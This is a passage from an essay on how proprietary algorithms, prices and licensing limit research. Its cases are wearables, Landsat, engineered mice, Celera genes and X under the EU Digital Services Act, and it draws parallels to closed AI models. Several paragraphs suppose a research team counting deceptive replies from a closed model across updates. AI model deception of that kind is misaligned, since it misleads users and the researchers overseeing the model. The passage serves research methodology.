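The averages were close, at 52 and 55 milliseconds, but the standard deviation fell from about 35 milliseconds in the first file to 24 in the second (variances of 1,240 and 572). The correlation between the two series was 0.67, so either one accounts for only about 45% of the variation in the other. A researcher who wanted the volunteer's long-run average would hardly have noticed the difference, but one looking for unusually bad days would have picked different days from each file.

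Onnela attributed the discrepancy to a change in Apple's formula between the two exports. According to AppleInsider's *Apple Watch 'black box' algorithms unreliable for medical research*, Apple replied that it does not apply such changes to past data. It could not explain the discrepancy but suggested that third-party export apps might cause problems. The app could have caused it, for instance by starting to average more readings for each day, which would have reduced the spread and left the mean about the same. Walch and Chee (2025), in *Revisiting customized algorithms for research grade devices*, treat the formula change as established, but the evidence does not establish it.

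Exporting the data twice on the same day, once through the app and once through Apple's own export function, would have helped to distinguish between the explanations. The test also covered only one person, one watch and one app, so it can't show how common such discrepancies are or how large they usually get. It does show that the export date can matter, which was enough for Onnela's team to go back to medical-grade devices.

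### Four software upgrades and 250 wearers

*The effect of software and hardware version on Apple Watch activity measurement* (Sturrock, Moineddin and colleagues, 2025) provided better evidence four years later that Apple's measurements change. It used data from Canadians who had shared their watch histories for a study of exercise during the pandemic. Apple stores the software version with each heart-rate reading, so the researchers could find the day each person upgraded and compare the week before with the week after. As a control, they compared the two weeks before the upgrade with each other, since the software was the same in both.

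| Upgrade of the watch's software | Change in daily exercise minutes after upgrade | Change between the two weeks before it |
|---|---|---|
| Version 5 to 6 | +1% | −1% |
| Version 6 to 7 | −8% | +10% |
| Version 7 to 8 | +13% | 0% |
| Version 8 to 9 | −9% | +4% |

The upgrade to version 8 is the most convincing case. Exercise minutes rose by 13%, but the watch's estimate of calories burned in activity did not change. Both should have gone up if people had moved more. The fall after the upgrade to version 7 is weaker evidence, because the same people had recorded an unusually active week just before upgrading and may have returned to normal.

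Taken at face value, these figures mean that someone who recorded 50 minutes a day on version 6 and never changed their habits would have recorded 46 on version 7, 52 on version 8 and 47 on version 9. Apple released version 8 in September 2021, so researchers studying the pandemic who ignored software versions could have mistaken the effect of the upgrade for a recovery in people's fitness. Sturrock and colleagues found no effect from buying a newer watch, but they had to pool all the models, which could have hidden opposite effects in different models.

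### How ActiGraph turns movement into counts

Apple does not publish its definition of an exercise minute in enough detail for researchers to recalculate one. Researchers long had the same problem with ActiGraph, a Florida company that makes motion sensors for research. *Quantification of acceleration as activity counts in ActiGraph wearable* (Neishabouri, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) reports that the company's devices had appeared in more than 20,000 papers by the end of 2021. Most of this research used a measure called the activity count.

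An ActiGraph device measures acceleration many times a second. Early models had too little memory and battery power to keep all those readings, so they filtered the signal, added up the movement in each epoch (a fixed period, typically 10 to 60 seconds) and stored only the total, called the count. The count is not a number of steps or anything else one could observe, and 300 counts from one brand may mean a different amount of movement from 300 counts from another. Researchers therefore rely on cut-offs to classify activity. *Mechanical and free living comparisons of four generations of the Actigraph activity monitor* (Ried-Larsen, Brønd and colleagues, 2012) uses a set that treats fewer than 17 counts in 10 seconds as sedentary, up to 333 as light activity, up to 1,000 as moderate and anything higher as vigorous.

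For its recent devices, the company's software calculates counts from the stored acceleration in six steps, separately for each direction of movement.

1. Resampling: it converts the signal to 30 readings a second.
2. Filtering: it suppresses rhythms that are too slow or too fast to be typical human movement. The filter responds most strongly at 0.76 cycles a second and half as strongly at about 0.21 and 2.15.
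3. Scaling: it multiplies each filtered reading by about 17.127, to match the range of the company's early AM7164 model, and drops any minus sign.
4. Thresholding: it replaces values above 128 with 128 and values below 4 with 0, and rounds the rest down to whole numbers.
5. Averaging: it takes the mean of every three readings and rounds down again, which leaves 10 values a second.
6. Summing: it adds up those values over the epoch.

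The filter in the second step is a weighted sum:

y(i) = b₀x(i) + b₁x(i−1) + … + b₇x(i−7) − a₁y(i−1) − … − a₇y(i−7)

Here x is the resampled signal, y is the filtered signal, and the a's and b's are fixed weights. Each filtered reading depends on the latest eight resampled readings and the previous seven filtered ones.

Here is an invented fifth of a second, or six readings, starting from the filter's output.

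| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered | −0.31 | −0.15 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Scaled, sign dropped | 5.31 | 2.57 | 0.34 | 3.25 | 6.34 | 8.91 |
| Thresholded | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 8 |

The first three readings average 1.67, which becomes 1, and the last three average 4.67, which becomes 4, for a total of 5 counts. Without the thresholds and rounding, the total would be 8.9. If every fifth of a second in a 10-second epoch were like this one, the person would get 250 counts, which is light activity, instead of about 445, which is moderate. These technical choices greatly change the counts for gentle movement, and nobody could guess them from the word "count".

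Counts also level off, and can even fall, when someone runs faster than about 10 kilometres an hour, because the filter suppresses the rhythms that fast running produces.

### Working out the formula from outside

ActiGraph had released some technical specifications, and an earlier team used them to imitate the formula. Their version explained 94.2% of the variation in counts but classified the intensity of activity poorly. Brønd, Andersen and Arvidsson (2017), in *Generating ActiGraph counts from raw acceleration recorded by an alternative monitor*, studied the formula more directly. They could feed artificial movement data to the company's program, ActiLife, because it ran on their own computer and accepted files in a documented format.

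They gave ActiLife sine waves at 100 frequencies, from one cycle every 100 seconds to ten cycles a second, and used the resulting counts to estimate the filter. Then they kept the frequency fixed and increased the wave's strength. ActiLife registered nothing below 0.068 g (1 g is the acceleration of a falling object), although the specified threshold was 0.05 g.

In a test of the reconstruction, nine people wore an ActiGraph taped to a rival device, the Axivity AX3, for 24 hours. Daily activity calculated from the Axivity data was on average 2.2% higher than in ActiGraph's own counts, and the two methods nearly always agreed on intensity. Counts for single 10-second epochs were less reliable. For the person with the worst match, most differences fell between −156 and +140 counts, which is large compared with the 333-count threshold between light and moderate activity.

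In a larger study, *Comparison of Child and Adolescent Physical Activity Levels From Open-Source Versus ActiGraph Counts*, Clevenger, Mackintosh and colleagues (2022) had 488 children wear an ActiGraph for a week and calculated their counts with both the open-source and ActiGraph methods. The results differed by only 1.4 to 2.6 minutes of moderate or vigorous activity a day. Brønd was one of the researchers, but the large sample and very close agreement are reassuring.

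Neishabouri and colleagues, a team from ActiGraph and several universities, published the real algorithm the same year. Brønd and colleagues had matched its outputs well without finding the actual mechanism. They had most of the steps right, but several were in a different order, and their filter was considerably more complicated than the real one.

### What publication could not repair

ActiGraph also released its algorithm as free Python code. On 4,000 simulated recordings, the code gave exactly the same counts as the company's own programs. Anyone with stored raw acceleration data can now recompute a study's counts, choose a different epoch, or apply the old cut-offs to data from another brand.

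Studies that had stored only counts gained much less. ActiGraph has offered raw recordings over several days only since 2010, so data from older devices contain no raw recordings from which to recompute counts. Many different movements would produce the 5 counts in the example, so no one can work out the original movement from the total. Users of the Actiwatch, a rival device, had the same problem when Philips discontinued it. *Comparative analysis and conversion between Actiwatch and ActiGraph open-source counts* (Lee, Neishabouri and colleagues, 2023) offers a way to convert Actiwatch counts into ActiGraph counts, but describes the result as an approximation because the Actiwatch data had permanently lost information.

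Publication also did not make the generations of ActiGraph devices interchangeable. The AM7164 sensed movement with a small lever and filtered it in its circuits, while later models use a different kind of sensor. Ried-Larsen and colleagues mounted 22 devices from each of four generations on a machine that shook them at known speeds. The AM7164 gave higher counts than the newer models for the slowest and fastest movements and lower counts in between, so no single multiplier can convert its counts into theirs.

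Twenty adults then wore an AM7164 and a newer GT3X for a day. The GT3X recorded 8% less activity on average and almost 27 more sedentary minutes. Two people reached the guideline of 30 active minutes on the old device but not on the new one. A special setting on the GT3X removed the average difference but added three minutes of moderate activity. In Grydeland, Hansen and colleagues (2014), *Comparison of three generations of ActiGraph activity monitors under free-living conditions*, sixteen nine-year-olds wore three generations at once, and readings from the two newer ones differed from the AM7164's by about 10% and 12%. A national survey that replaced its devices between two rounds could easily report a change of that size in children's habits even if those habits had stayed the same.

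The published code also starts from the acceleration the device reports, which may not be fully raw. When one of Brønd's volunteers went for a long, hard run, the ActiGraph's signal was visibly weaker than that of the Axivity taped to it. The researchers ran the ActiGraph's signal through their own formula and got the same intensities as ActiLife, so the difference must have arisen inside the device.

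Sleep research has a further problem because it applies another formula to the counts. Walch and Chee describe a study in which ActiLife and an open-source program gave different results on identical data, although both supposedly used the same sleep algorithm.

### Raw signals, version records and paired devices

Most of these researchers recommend storing the raw signal. Research devices generally do this. But consumer devices often discard the signal to save battery and storage, according to *Navigating the Choice Between Wrist-Worn Research- and Consumer-Grade Wearables to Monitor Movement Behaviours*, a paper from February 2026. Walch and Chee add that raw data takes a long time to transfer wirelessly. Customers probably won't accept that delay, though researchers may.

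Recording the version of the firmware, the software built into the device, takes much less effort. Walch and Chee think that few older papers, if any, include it. Researchers can easily miss a change because, according to ActiGraph's *ActiLife Menu Items*, the program installs the latest firmware whenever they prepare a device for a new recording, and they have to contact the company to stop it. The same device may therefore have measured a child slightly differently at nine and at eleven.

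Researchers also need to know which firmware version they used to tell whether a published correction applies to their data. In 2016 ActiGraph discovered that five firmware versions had weakened the raw signal on some devices, and it published a correction method, which is listed in ActiGraph's *White Papers and eBooks*.

Some manufacturers have become more helpful. Oura, which makes a sensor ring, lets researchers freeze the firmware during a study and announces major updates months ahead. Walch and Chee think this is enough notice for most studies. They do not think researchers should always stay on the old version, since updates usually correct errors. They suggest borrowing a practice from brain imaging, where researchers test the same people before and after a change of scanner or software and use the results to link the old measurements to the new ones.

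Such comparisons go out of date. *Assessment of Wrist-Worn Activity Tracker Accuracy for Measuring Sedentary Behavior in Outpatients With Cardiovascular Disease* (September 2026) tested a Fitbit with the firmware available between October 2022 and March 2023, and limits its findings to that firmware. The evidence was more than three years old when the paper came out. *Inferential Validity of Digital Health Measures* (2026) recommends deciding in advance when to repeat analyses, and periodically checking a wearable against a better reference measure.

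### Which remedies work through an API?

Researchers can apply a new formula to raw acceleration data years later because the data record a movement that happened whether or not anyone measured it. A closed model's reply has no similar record of an independent event behind it, because the model produced the behaviour as well as the text. Even if the developer shared the model's internal calculations, they would describe only the run that produced that reply. Researchers can therefore rescore saved replies, but cannot learn from them how the model would have answered a different prompt.

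Version records and the control week that Sturrock and colleagues used both carry over well to research on closed AI models. Suppose the invented team uses a model name that always points to the current version, and the developer announces an update. The team could send its 500 prompts twice before the update, a week apart, and once after. If it finds 60 deceptive replies, then 57, then 20, the update is the likely cause of the drop. If it finds 60, 38 and 20, something was already changing, and a simple before-and-after comparison would have led the team to attribute the whole drop to the update. This method only works if the team knows when the update happens, so it can't be used for silent updates.

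Reconstructing a formula from its outputs is a method that transfers poorly to closed AI models. ActiLife always gives the same counts for the same file, and its filter has 15 adjustable weights. A leading language model has billions and can answer the same prompt differently each time. If the terms of use allowed it, a team could train a copy on the model's replies, and the copy might well match the original on ordinary prompts, but a match on rare misbehaviour would be the hardest to achieve and to check. Brønd's reconstruction was otherwise accurate but used the wrong filter. Similarly, a copy that deceives as often as the original may do so for different internal reasons.

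Side-by-side testing can link old results to new ones when the model is a measuring device, such as a grader of other models' replies. It can't do so when the model's own behaviour is under study, because each model produces different behaviour, while two sensors on one hip record the same walk. Graders can be checked with a set of replies whose correct grades people have already agreed on. Like the shaking machine for sensors, this set gives every new grader the same known input.

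Researchers can also keep old sensors. Ried-Larsen and colleagues borrowed AM7164 devices that two research centres had bought between 2003 and 2005, and tested them beside a model from 2011. *Validation of an Open-Source Smartwatch for Continuous Monitoring of Physical Activity and Heart Rate in Adults*, from May 2025, tests a watch with an open design, partly because the hardware and formulas of commercial watches often disappear when the product is discontinued. An open-weight model offers AI researchers similar protection. But if they need to study a closed model, they cannot borrow an old copy from another laboratory once the developer has switched it off.

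## Landsat images and engineered mice before and after access was opened

None of the cases so far gives a reliable figure for how much research a restriction prevents. The number of papers using Twitter data fell by 13% in 2024, but nobody knows how many there would have been if access had stayed free. Economists have made better estimates for satellite images, laboratory mice and human genes. Restrictions on all three eased at known dates, and each change affected some of the material more than the rest, so the economists could compare the more affected material with the less affected.

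### Landsat as a business

The American Landsat satellites have recorded images of the Earth's land since 1972. Each image covers a fixed block of about 115 by 115 miles. The satellites return to the same blocks repeatedly, so researchers can watch a forest shrink or a city spread over decades.

Landsat images were fairly cheap at first. In 1984 Congress passed a law to commercialise the programme, and a year later a new company, EOSAT, took over the two satellites then operating, according to NASA Earth Observatory. The price of an image rose from $650 to $3,700 and then to $4,400. The increases began under the government agency that ran Landsat before EOSAT, because it had to recover its costs from users. EOSAT's customers also could not share images with other researchers. Many users switched to free weather satellite images, which show far less detail.

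In 1995 the government took the Landsat programme back, cut the price of an image to $2,500 and let scientists share images freely. In the years just before 2008, an image cost about $600.

### What the 1995 change did

*Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science* (Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan, 2020) studies the effects of the 1995 change using about 24,000 papers that mention Landsat. The number of these papers grew quickly until 1985, stayed roughly flat under EOSAT, and climbed steeply after 1995. Earth and environmental science as a whole showed no such break.

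A rising curve is weak evidence by itself, because much else changed in the 1990s. The better evidence comes from clouds. Cloud cover and technical faults meant that by 1985 Landsat had plenty of clear images of some blocks and few of others. A price cut does little for research on a place with hardly any images to buy. The researchers therefore split the blocks at the median number of good images and compared the two groups before and after 1995, a method called difference-in-differences:

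effect = (well-covered blocks after − before) − (poorly covered blocks after − before)

Suppose papers about well-covered blocks rose from 10 to 40 a year, and papers about poorly covered ones rose from 10 to 15. The method would attribute 5 of the 30 extra papers about well-covered blocks to general growth in the field and the other 25 to better access. The actual model also adjusts for lasting differences between blocks and for anything that affected all blocks in a given year.

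Nagaraj and colleagues found that papers per block tripled relative to the poorly covered blocks, and highly cited papers increased sixfold. Both started from a low base, since the average block had 0.15 papers a year, about one every seven years, and a highly cited paper about once every 500 years. The threefold increase is the more reliable figure because the sixfold one concerns very rare events.

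Deserts have clearer skies than rainforests, and interest in dry places might have grown after 1995 for unrelated reasons. To test this, the researchers compared Landsat papers with over 50,000 other papers in earth and environmental science, matched to blocks in the same way. The Landsat papers still increased disproportionately. The result also held when they left out China, where science was expanding fast, and new images arriving after 1995 did not explain it.

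Displacement is harder to rule out. If cheaper images drew scientists away from cloudy places towards clear ones, the comparison would count the move as both a loss for the cloudy places and a gain for the clear ones, and so exaggerate the total effect. But poorly covered blocks also got cheaper images, which makes the comparison understate the effect. The factor of 3 measures a gap between two groups of places, so the new policy need not have tripled Landsat research worldwide.

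The study also can't separate the effect of the lower price from that of the freedom to share. The average paper covered three places, and measuring change takes at least two images of each, so the images for one study cost at least $26,400 under EOSAT and $15,000 afterwards. That was still a lot of money for most university departments. But three teams sharing the same set would pay $5,000 each, and Nagaraj and colleagues think the freedom to share was perhaps the more important change.

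### Newcomers and the places they studied

Most of the growth came from researchers with less money, at universities outside the world's top 50 and in countries that were not rich. Papers by newcomers to Landsat covered 3,982 places that no earlier Landsat paper had studied, compared with 1,965 for papers with at least one established user. Newcomers wrote more papers, but each of their papers was also 15% more likely to cover a new place.

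Newcomers mostly worked closer to home. Outside the United States, the new places were on average 3,196 km from the people who studied them. The average would have been 5,799 km if established users had studied the same places. Newcomers also studied new subjects, such as a freshwater snail in China that helps spread schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease.

These findings about newcomers are descriptive because Nagaraj and colleagues did not base them on the comparison between clear and cloudy blocks. Some of the newcomers might therefore have arrived anyway as science grew in their countries.

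### Free images from 2008

The US Geological Survey (USGS), which keeps the archive, announced in April 2008 that it would make all of its more than 2 million Landsat images free, according to USGS (2023). It finished doing so that December. Before then, people bought at most 3,000 images a month. USGS (2020) reported the 100 millionth download in March 2020, an average of about 740,000 a month since the images became free, not counting copies from cloud companies.

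Downloads rose about 250-fold, but research certainly did not grow as much, since people may never open an image they downloaded for free, whereas they will use one they paid $600 for. USGS reports that Landsat citations rose strongly after the release, but it has no comparison group like the one for 1995.

Free images also changed how people did the research. Mike Wulder of the Canadian Forest Service told USGS that a researcher used to be lucky to get one clear image per growing season. Once the archive opened, scientists wrote programs that combine many images of the same place to remove clouds and haze, which would have been too expensive to do routinely at $4,400 an image.

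In 2018 the US government was considering charging for Landsat images again. According to USGS, a federal advisory group concluded that fees "would not be worth the economic, legal, societal or political costs". *Satellite Remote Sensing of Alpine Vegetation Dynamics*, a 2026 review, still calls free access fragile because it depends on continued political commitment.

### DuPont's terms for mice

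Biologists study many human diseases in genetically altered mice. In the 1980s they developed three powerful ways to engineer these mice. Knock-out mice lack a chosen gene. The OncoMouse, which Harvard researchers created with funding from DuPont, carries an added gene that makes it prone to cancer. Cre-lox, invented at DuPont, can switch off a gene in just one tissue.

All three were patented, but the University of Utah never enforced its patent on knock-out mice, and researchers could buy them at roughly cost from the Jackson Laboratory, a non-profit breeder in Maine. DuPont controlled the patents on the other two and required a licence from anyone who wanted to receive or share the mice. Under the terms described in *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2008), researchers had to report their progress to DuPont every year and accept limits on giving mice to colleagues.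 DuPont would also get a share of the revenue from any commercial product their work led to, an arrangement known as a reach-through right.

Few institutions signed. From 1992 the Jackson Laboratory supplied OncoMice without a licence, so academics could get them but risked a lawsuit, particularly if their work had commercial uses. Cre-lox mice were harder to find because no public supplier stocked them. A researcher could ask a colleague, who often wanted to be a co-author in return, or spend at least 18 months making a new mouse.

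The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's medical research agency, eventually negotiated better terms. Its *Memorandum of Understanding* on Cre-lox, which took effect on 1 July 1998, let NIH scientists use the technology free for non-commercial research and required DuPont to offer the same terms to institutions that NIH funded. Work on plants and anything done for a company's direct benefit still needed DuPont's permission. Non-profit institutions that received mice from NIH could not pass them on, but the Jackson Laboratory could now breed and distribute them under a separate agreement. Russo's *Technology Transfer Pact Could Be A Model for Future Agreements* describes that agreement.

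The OncoMouse agreement followed after four years of negotiation, according to Fenwick's *Managing Innovation*. NIH's *Memorandum of Understanding* (1999) gives its effective date as 1 July 1999, although NIH did not sign it until January 2000. The agreement expressly barred academics from using the mice to test compounds for companies. DuPont thus kept its commercial market under both agreements, but Murray and colleagues report that the company gave up its reach-through claims on academic research.

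### Follow-on research before and after the agreements

Murray and colleagues counted citations up to 2006 for each of 2,223 papers from 1992 to 1998 that had introduced new mice. The agreements affected 52 Cre-lox mice and 160 OncoMice. The control group contained 2,171 knock-out mice and 255 with natural mutations, whose availability did not change. The researchers' interviews suggested that nearly everyone who cited such a paper had used the mouse.

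In simplified form, their model is:

ln(expected citations) = γ + β + δ + ψ × open

Here γ stands for the particular paper, β for the calendar year and δ for the paper's age. Including γ means that a paper about a famous mouse is compared only with itself. "Open" is 0 before an agreement and 1 afterwards, with a separate adjustment for the agreement year and the next. The control papers show how citations normally change with time and age. The estimate of e^ψ was 1.21, an increase of 21%. A paper that would otherwise have had 18 citations in a year, about the average, received nearly 22.

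| Papers citing an affected mouse | Change up to 2003 | Change in 2004–2006 |
|---|---|---|
| All | +15% | +32% |
| Senior author had not cited it before | +19% | +36% |
| Senior author had cited it before | not significant | +21% |
| With a keyword new to that mouse | +20% | +35% |
| With no new keyword | not significant | not significant |
| In a journal new to that mouse | +22% | +27% |
| In a journal that had cited it before | not significant | +23% |

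At first, then, nearly all the measurable growth came from new people and new subjects. Established users increased their output only later.

The two technologies also had different effects, apparently because DuPont had restricted them differently. After the Cre-lox agreement, citations in basic research journals rose by 78%, and those in applied journals may have fallen. After the OncoMouse agreement, applied citations rose by 56% and basic ones did not change significantly. Scientists had lacked Cre-lox mice, but they could already get OncoMice, where the main obstacle was the legal risk of doing work with commercial uses. This explanation makes sense, but the sample included only 52 Cre-lox mice, so I would not put much weight on the exact 78%.

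Some of the increase may not be new research. Before the agreements, a scientist who used an unlicensed mouse had a reason not to cite the paper that introduced it. Murray and colleagues doubt that researchers chose their citations so strategically, and the new keywords support this view, because a scientist who merely stopped hiding a mouse would not need to change subject. Murray and colleagues also acknowledge that OncoMouse citations began to rise somewhat before the agreement. If researchers switched from knock-out mice to Cre-lox mice, the control group would have lost citations, which would exaggerate the benefit.

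*Of Mice and Academics* (Aghion, Murray and colleagues 2016), the journal version of the study, found that the agreements did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice. Companies might still object that nobody will invent new tools if they have to give them away. The finding is reassuring about mice made with existing methods, but it doesn't settle whether a company would pay to invent a new method like Cre-lox.

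### Genes that Celera sequenced first

Celera, a company founded in 1998, raced the publicly funded Human Genome Project to read the human genome. Both published drafts in February 2001. Celera then stopped sequencing, and by 2003 the public project had read every gene in Celera's draft and made the data public. For up to two years, some genes were available only from Celera.

During that time, anyone could look at Celera's data after agreeing not to redistribute or commercialise it. Drug companies paid $5 million to $15 million a year for fuller access, and universities paid $7,500 to $15,000 per laboratory. Anyone who wanted to develop a product had to negotiate a licence.

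*Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams, 2010) identified 1,682 such genes among the 27,882 then known. By 2009, an average of 1.2 papers had linked each of them to a trait or disease, compared with 2.1 for other genes first read in 2001. Companies and hospitals offered diagnostic tests for 3% of them, compared with 5.4% of the others.

This comparison is unfair to Celera, because the public project had deliberately started with genes of known medical importance. Adjusting for how much scientists had written about each gene before 2001 reduces the gap from 0.88 papers to 0.33. Williams also used two stricter tests. One followed the same genes before and after they became public, and the other compared 1,047 Celera genes that became public in 2002 with 635 that followed in 2003. Earlier research on these genes did not predict their release year.

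Williams concludes that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development by about 20% to 30%. The adjusted estimates for individual outcomes vary more widely, from roughly 12% to 45% of the average, so the 20% to 30% figure is best read as a summary.

The restrictions also had effects after they ended. Once the genes released in 2003 were public, scientists published about as many papers on them each year as on the 2002 group. But scientists still knew less about what the 2003 genes did, and the gap was consistent with losing one year of research and never making it up.

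Academics had been free to use Celera's data for non-commercial research all along. Williams suggests that unclear terms put some of them off. One scientist was unsure whether the ban on redistribution prevented her from sharing the data with her own graduate students.

This doesn't prove that the world would have been better off without Celera. After Celera entered the race, the public project moved its completion date up from 2005 to 2003, and many observers credit the competition. Some scientists may have worked on other genes instead, in which case biology as a whole lost less than 20% to 30%.

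### Do the estimates apply to closed models?

These cases apply best to prices and terms of use for a model that the developer still offers. Academics who test closed models face uncertainty much like that of Celera's users, and clear written permission might increase research without costing the developer any revenue. Cheaper access could also change research methods, as it did for Landsat. The invented team sent each of its 500 prompts once. If it could afford to send each one 100 times, it could distinguish prompts that nearly always produce deception from those that do so once in 20 attempts.

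Newcomers may matter even more for research on misaligned behaviour than they did for Landsat, because a small group of approved researchers will tend to test the situations they know. A newcomer in Dhaka might think to check whether a bookkeeping assistant is as honest in Bengali as in English.

For withdrawn models, the estimates are probably too low. A Landsat image that nobody could afford in 1988 was still in the archive when it became free in 2008. Mice can be bred for generations, and a human gene is the same whoever sequences it first. The restrictions mostly delayed research on them, though in Celera's case even a delay did lasting harm. When a developer shuts down a model for good, nobody can do the missing experiments later. Another team can't build a substitute in 18 months, as a determined biologist could with a mouse, and another company's model may behave quite differently.

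Supplying old models also costs more than supplying Landsat images. USGS puts the cost of delivering a free image at about ten cents, whereas a developer needs expensive chips for as long as it runs a model. The benefits of free images therefore don't show that every old model is worth keeping online.

The biggest difference between these cases and AI models is the risk of misuse. Landsat images, cancer-prone mice and gene sequences gave outsiders little new ability to hurt anyone, and DuPont's exclusions protected its income rather than the public. If an AI developer published a model's weights or removed its safeguards for every academic, it might help someone write malware or make a weapon, and it could not take the weights back. None of the three studies had to weigh that kind of harm against the benefits. The risk is much smaller when a developer discounts a model that the public can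 already buy or keeps an old model available, although an old model may have weaker safeguards than its successor.

Economists could try to measure the loss for AI directly. They could compare how many later papers use each snapshot when a developer retires some and keeps others of a similar age. They would face Williams's selection problem, because developers presumably retire the models that fewer people use. They would also struggle to count the papers, since so few name the exact snapshot.

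## The EU right to public platform data and the case against X

The US government could make Landsat images free because it owned them, but NIH had to persuade DuPont to give researchers easier access to the mice. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) compels the largest online platforms to give researchers data. X was the first company fined under the act, and a third of the fine was for obstructing researchers.

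### The duty in Article 40

The DSA covers online platforms of every size, but its strictest rules apply to very large platforms and search engines. The European Commission, the EU's executive, designates a service as very large if at least 45 million people in the EU, about a tenth of the population, use it each month. Above all, these services must look for systemic risks and reduce them (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Systemic risks are harms to society that come from a service's design or use, such as the spread of illegal content, interference with elections, or damage to fundamental rights, public health or children's well-being.

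The Commission enforces these rules itself. It can investigate a company and issue preliminary findings, which work like a charge that the company may answer. If it then confirms a breach, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. A company can avoid a final decision by offering binding commitments, much like a settlement. Each EU country also has a regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator, that supervises smaller services and advises the Commission through a joint board.

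Article 40 gives researchers two routes to data. Article 40(4) covers non-public data, for which a national regulator vets each request. Article 40(12) covers data that is already publicly accessible on the service, and here researchers apply to the company. They must meet five conditions:

1. They are independent of commercial interests.
2. They disclose who funds the research.
3. They can keep the data secure and protect personal information.
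4. They need the data they ask for, in that amount and for that long.
5. They will use it solely for research that helps people detect or understand systemic risks in the EU.

The service must then provide the data without undue delay, and in real time where technically possible. But the company initially decides whether an applicant meets the conditions, so it chooses who may examine it unless the Commission or a court overrules its decision.

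### Twelve researchers in eight months

The duty applied to X from 28 August 2023, a few months after the company ended free academic access. Much of what outsiders know about X's conduct comes from the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), a document of about 180 pages. Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee obtained the decision by subpoena and published it in January 2026, with many figures blacked out.

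For the first ten weeks, X had no procedure for researchers. It later told the Commission that they could have bought an API subscription or requested free access by writing to a general help address. None of the researchers the Commission interviewed had known they could use the address for this.

In its decision, the European Commission also blames X's prices for the "cessation or cancellation" of over a hundred projects between April and November 2023. This probably refers to a September 2023 survey by the Coalition for Independent Technology Research. If so, "cessation or cancellation" is too strong, because the survey counted about a hundred disrupted projects, including some that had only moved to another platform.

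X introduced an application form on 9 November 2023, after the Commission asked what it was doing for researchers. It received 151 applications in two months and approved none until 26 January 2024. The first version of its internal procedure had no clear steps for approving an applicant. Three employees reviewed the applications alongside their other work.

By 8 May 2024, X had admitted 12 researchers. In *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, Marsh and Seiling (2026) point out that the redactions left that month's acceptance rate of 4.7% visible. Together, the two figures imply about 255 applications. X was still considering some of these, so 4.7% is not its final approval rate.

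Applicants had little chance to correct a mistake. X used a Google form but had not turned on the option to send applicants a copy of their answers, so some could not check what they had written when X asked for more detail. X sometimes took more than a month to reply. Most rejections were standard emails that cited a legal condition without explaining why the applicant failed to meet it, and said that replies would not be read. X countered that it had answered 96.4% of applicants within a redacted number of days. But its first answer, usually after about a week, could be just a notice that the application was under review.

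Some researchers never applied because colleagues had told them applying was a waste of time. The acceptance rate doesn't count them, so it understates how many researchers X kept out.

### X's narrow reading of who qualifies

The main dispute over eligibility was about the word "solely" in the fifth condition. X argued that the data must "directly and exclusively" help people understand systemic risks in the EU. Marsh and Seiling give the example of a researcher who collects posts about elections in many countries, some in the EU, to study covert influence campaigns. X would object that the collection extends beyond the EU, and that the study is about how bad actors use X rather than how X works.

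The Commission answered that "solely" limits what researchers may do with the data, not how broad their project may be. Evidence from elsewhere can help explain a risk in Europe. X's second objection is particularly weak because the DSA's definition of systemic risk explicitly includes how people use a service.

X's reading also affected the research it approved. One successful applicant told the Commission that they had written their proposal to be "impossible for X to reject". X still asked three times for confirmation that the project would cover misinformation about certain elections and not misinformation in general.

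X rejected two applicants because they worked outside the EU, one of them after four months of questions. It argued that the DSA protects people in the EU and that sending their data abroad creates privacy risks. The Commission answered that the research must concern risks in the EU but the researcher can be anywhere, and that X is responsible for transferring the data lawfully.

The Commission also found that Article 40(12), unlike Article 40(4), does not require researchers to belong to an institution. X's form had compulsory fields for an organisation, and X internally instructed staff to reject applicants without a suitable one. X replied that the Commission had not shown that X had rejected anyone for this reason.

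The form also asked about indirect funding and the members of an organisation's board. X described the questions about organisations as optional suggestions for proving independence. Two researchers suspected that the company was trying to find out who funds research on it. Their worry was reasonable, because X was already suing the Center for Countering Digital Hate.

### Price, quotas and X's defence

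Article 40 does not mention price. X argued that researchers commonly pay for data and can get grants to do so. The Commission concluded that charging for access, at least when there is no free alternative, unlawfully keeps researchers from data they have a right to use. It noted that YouTube, Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and LinkedIn all gave qualified researchers free access.

From November 2023 X did not charge the researchers it approved, but they got much less than academics had received before.

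| | Academic API, until 2023 | Article 40(12) access, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers with access | thousands | 12 |
| Posts a month | 10 million | 1 million |
| Length of access | open-ended or fitted to the project | about six months |

One researcher asked for access until September 2026, when his project was due to end, but received it only until 30 June 2024. He was still negotiating for a larger quota as his access neared its end.

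X objected to any comparison with the old programme, arguing that companies will avoid doing more than the law requires if regulators treat their past generosity as the standard. This is a fair point about incentives, but it does not justify the quota, because researchers had told the Commission that a million posts a month was too few for some studies of systemic risk, whatever Twitter had once offered. Marsh and Seiling report that the length of access was the only point on which the Commission found no breach. X had extended access for all four researchers who asked, though only after the Commission's preliminary findings of July 2024.

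X also defended itself on privacy grounds, warning that hostile governments or rival businesses might pose as researchers and use the data to manipulate an election. The European Commission replied that those governments and businesses could simply buy the data. Approved researchers received the Pro plan, which X sold to anyone for $5,000 a month.

X also argued that it could not be expected to apply Article 40 properly until the Commission had issued detailed rules. According to the Commission, those rules concern access to non-public data, and Article 40(12) takes effect without further rules.

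Finally, X challenged the evidence. The Commission had analysed only four rejections in depth, chosen because X's reasoning looked especially poor. A survey the Commission cited relied on researchers who volunteered information about their applications. X is right that neither source can show how often it wrongly rejected applicants. But most of the case does not depend on that rate, because the approval dates, the standard quota and the internal instructions all come from X's own documents.

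### Is scraping lawful for researchers?

X's terms of service forbid scraping without the company's written consent. Researchers told the Commission that the ban deters them even if X never sues, because university ethics boards are reluctant to approve a project that breaks a platform's terms.

The Commission considers scraping necessary for some research. X's API does not let researchers test how a user's actions change the posts X recommends to that user. Researchers also need an independent way to check whether the API returns everything it should. Bekavac and Mayer did this kind of check for Instagram and TikTok by comparing what the platforms showed their sockpuppet accounts with what the official research tools returned.

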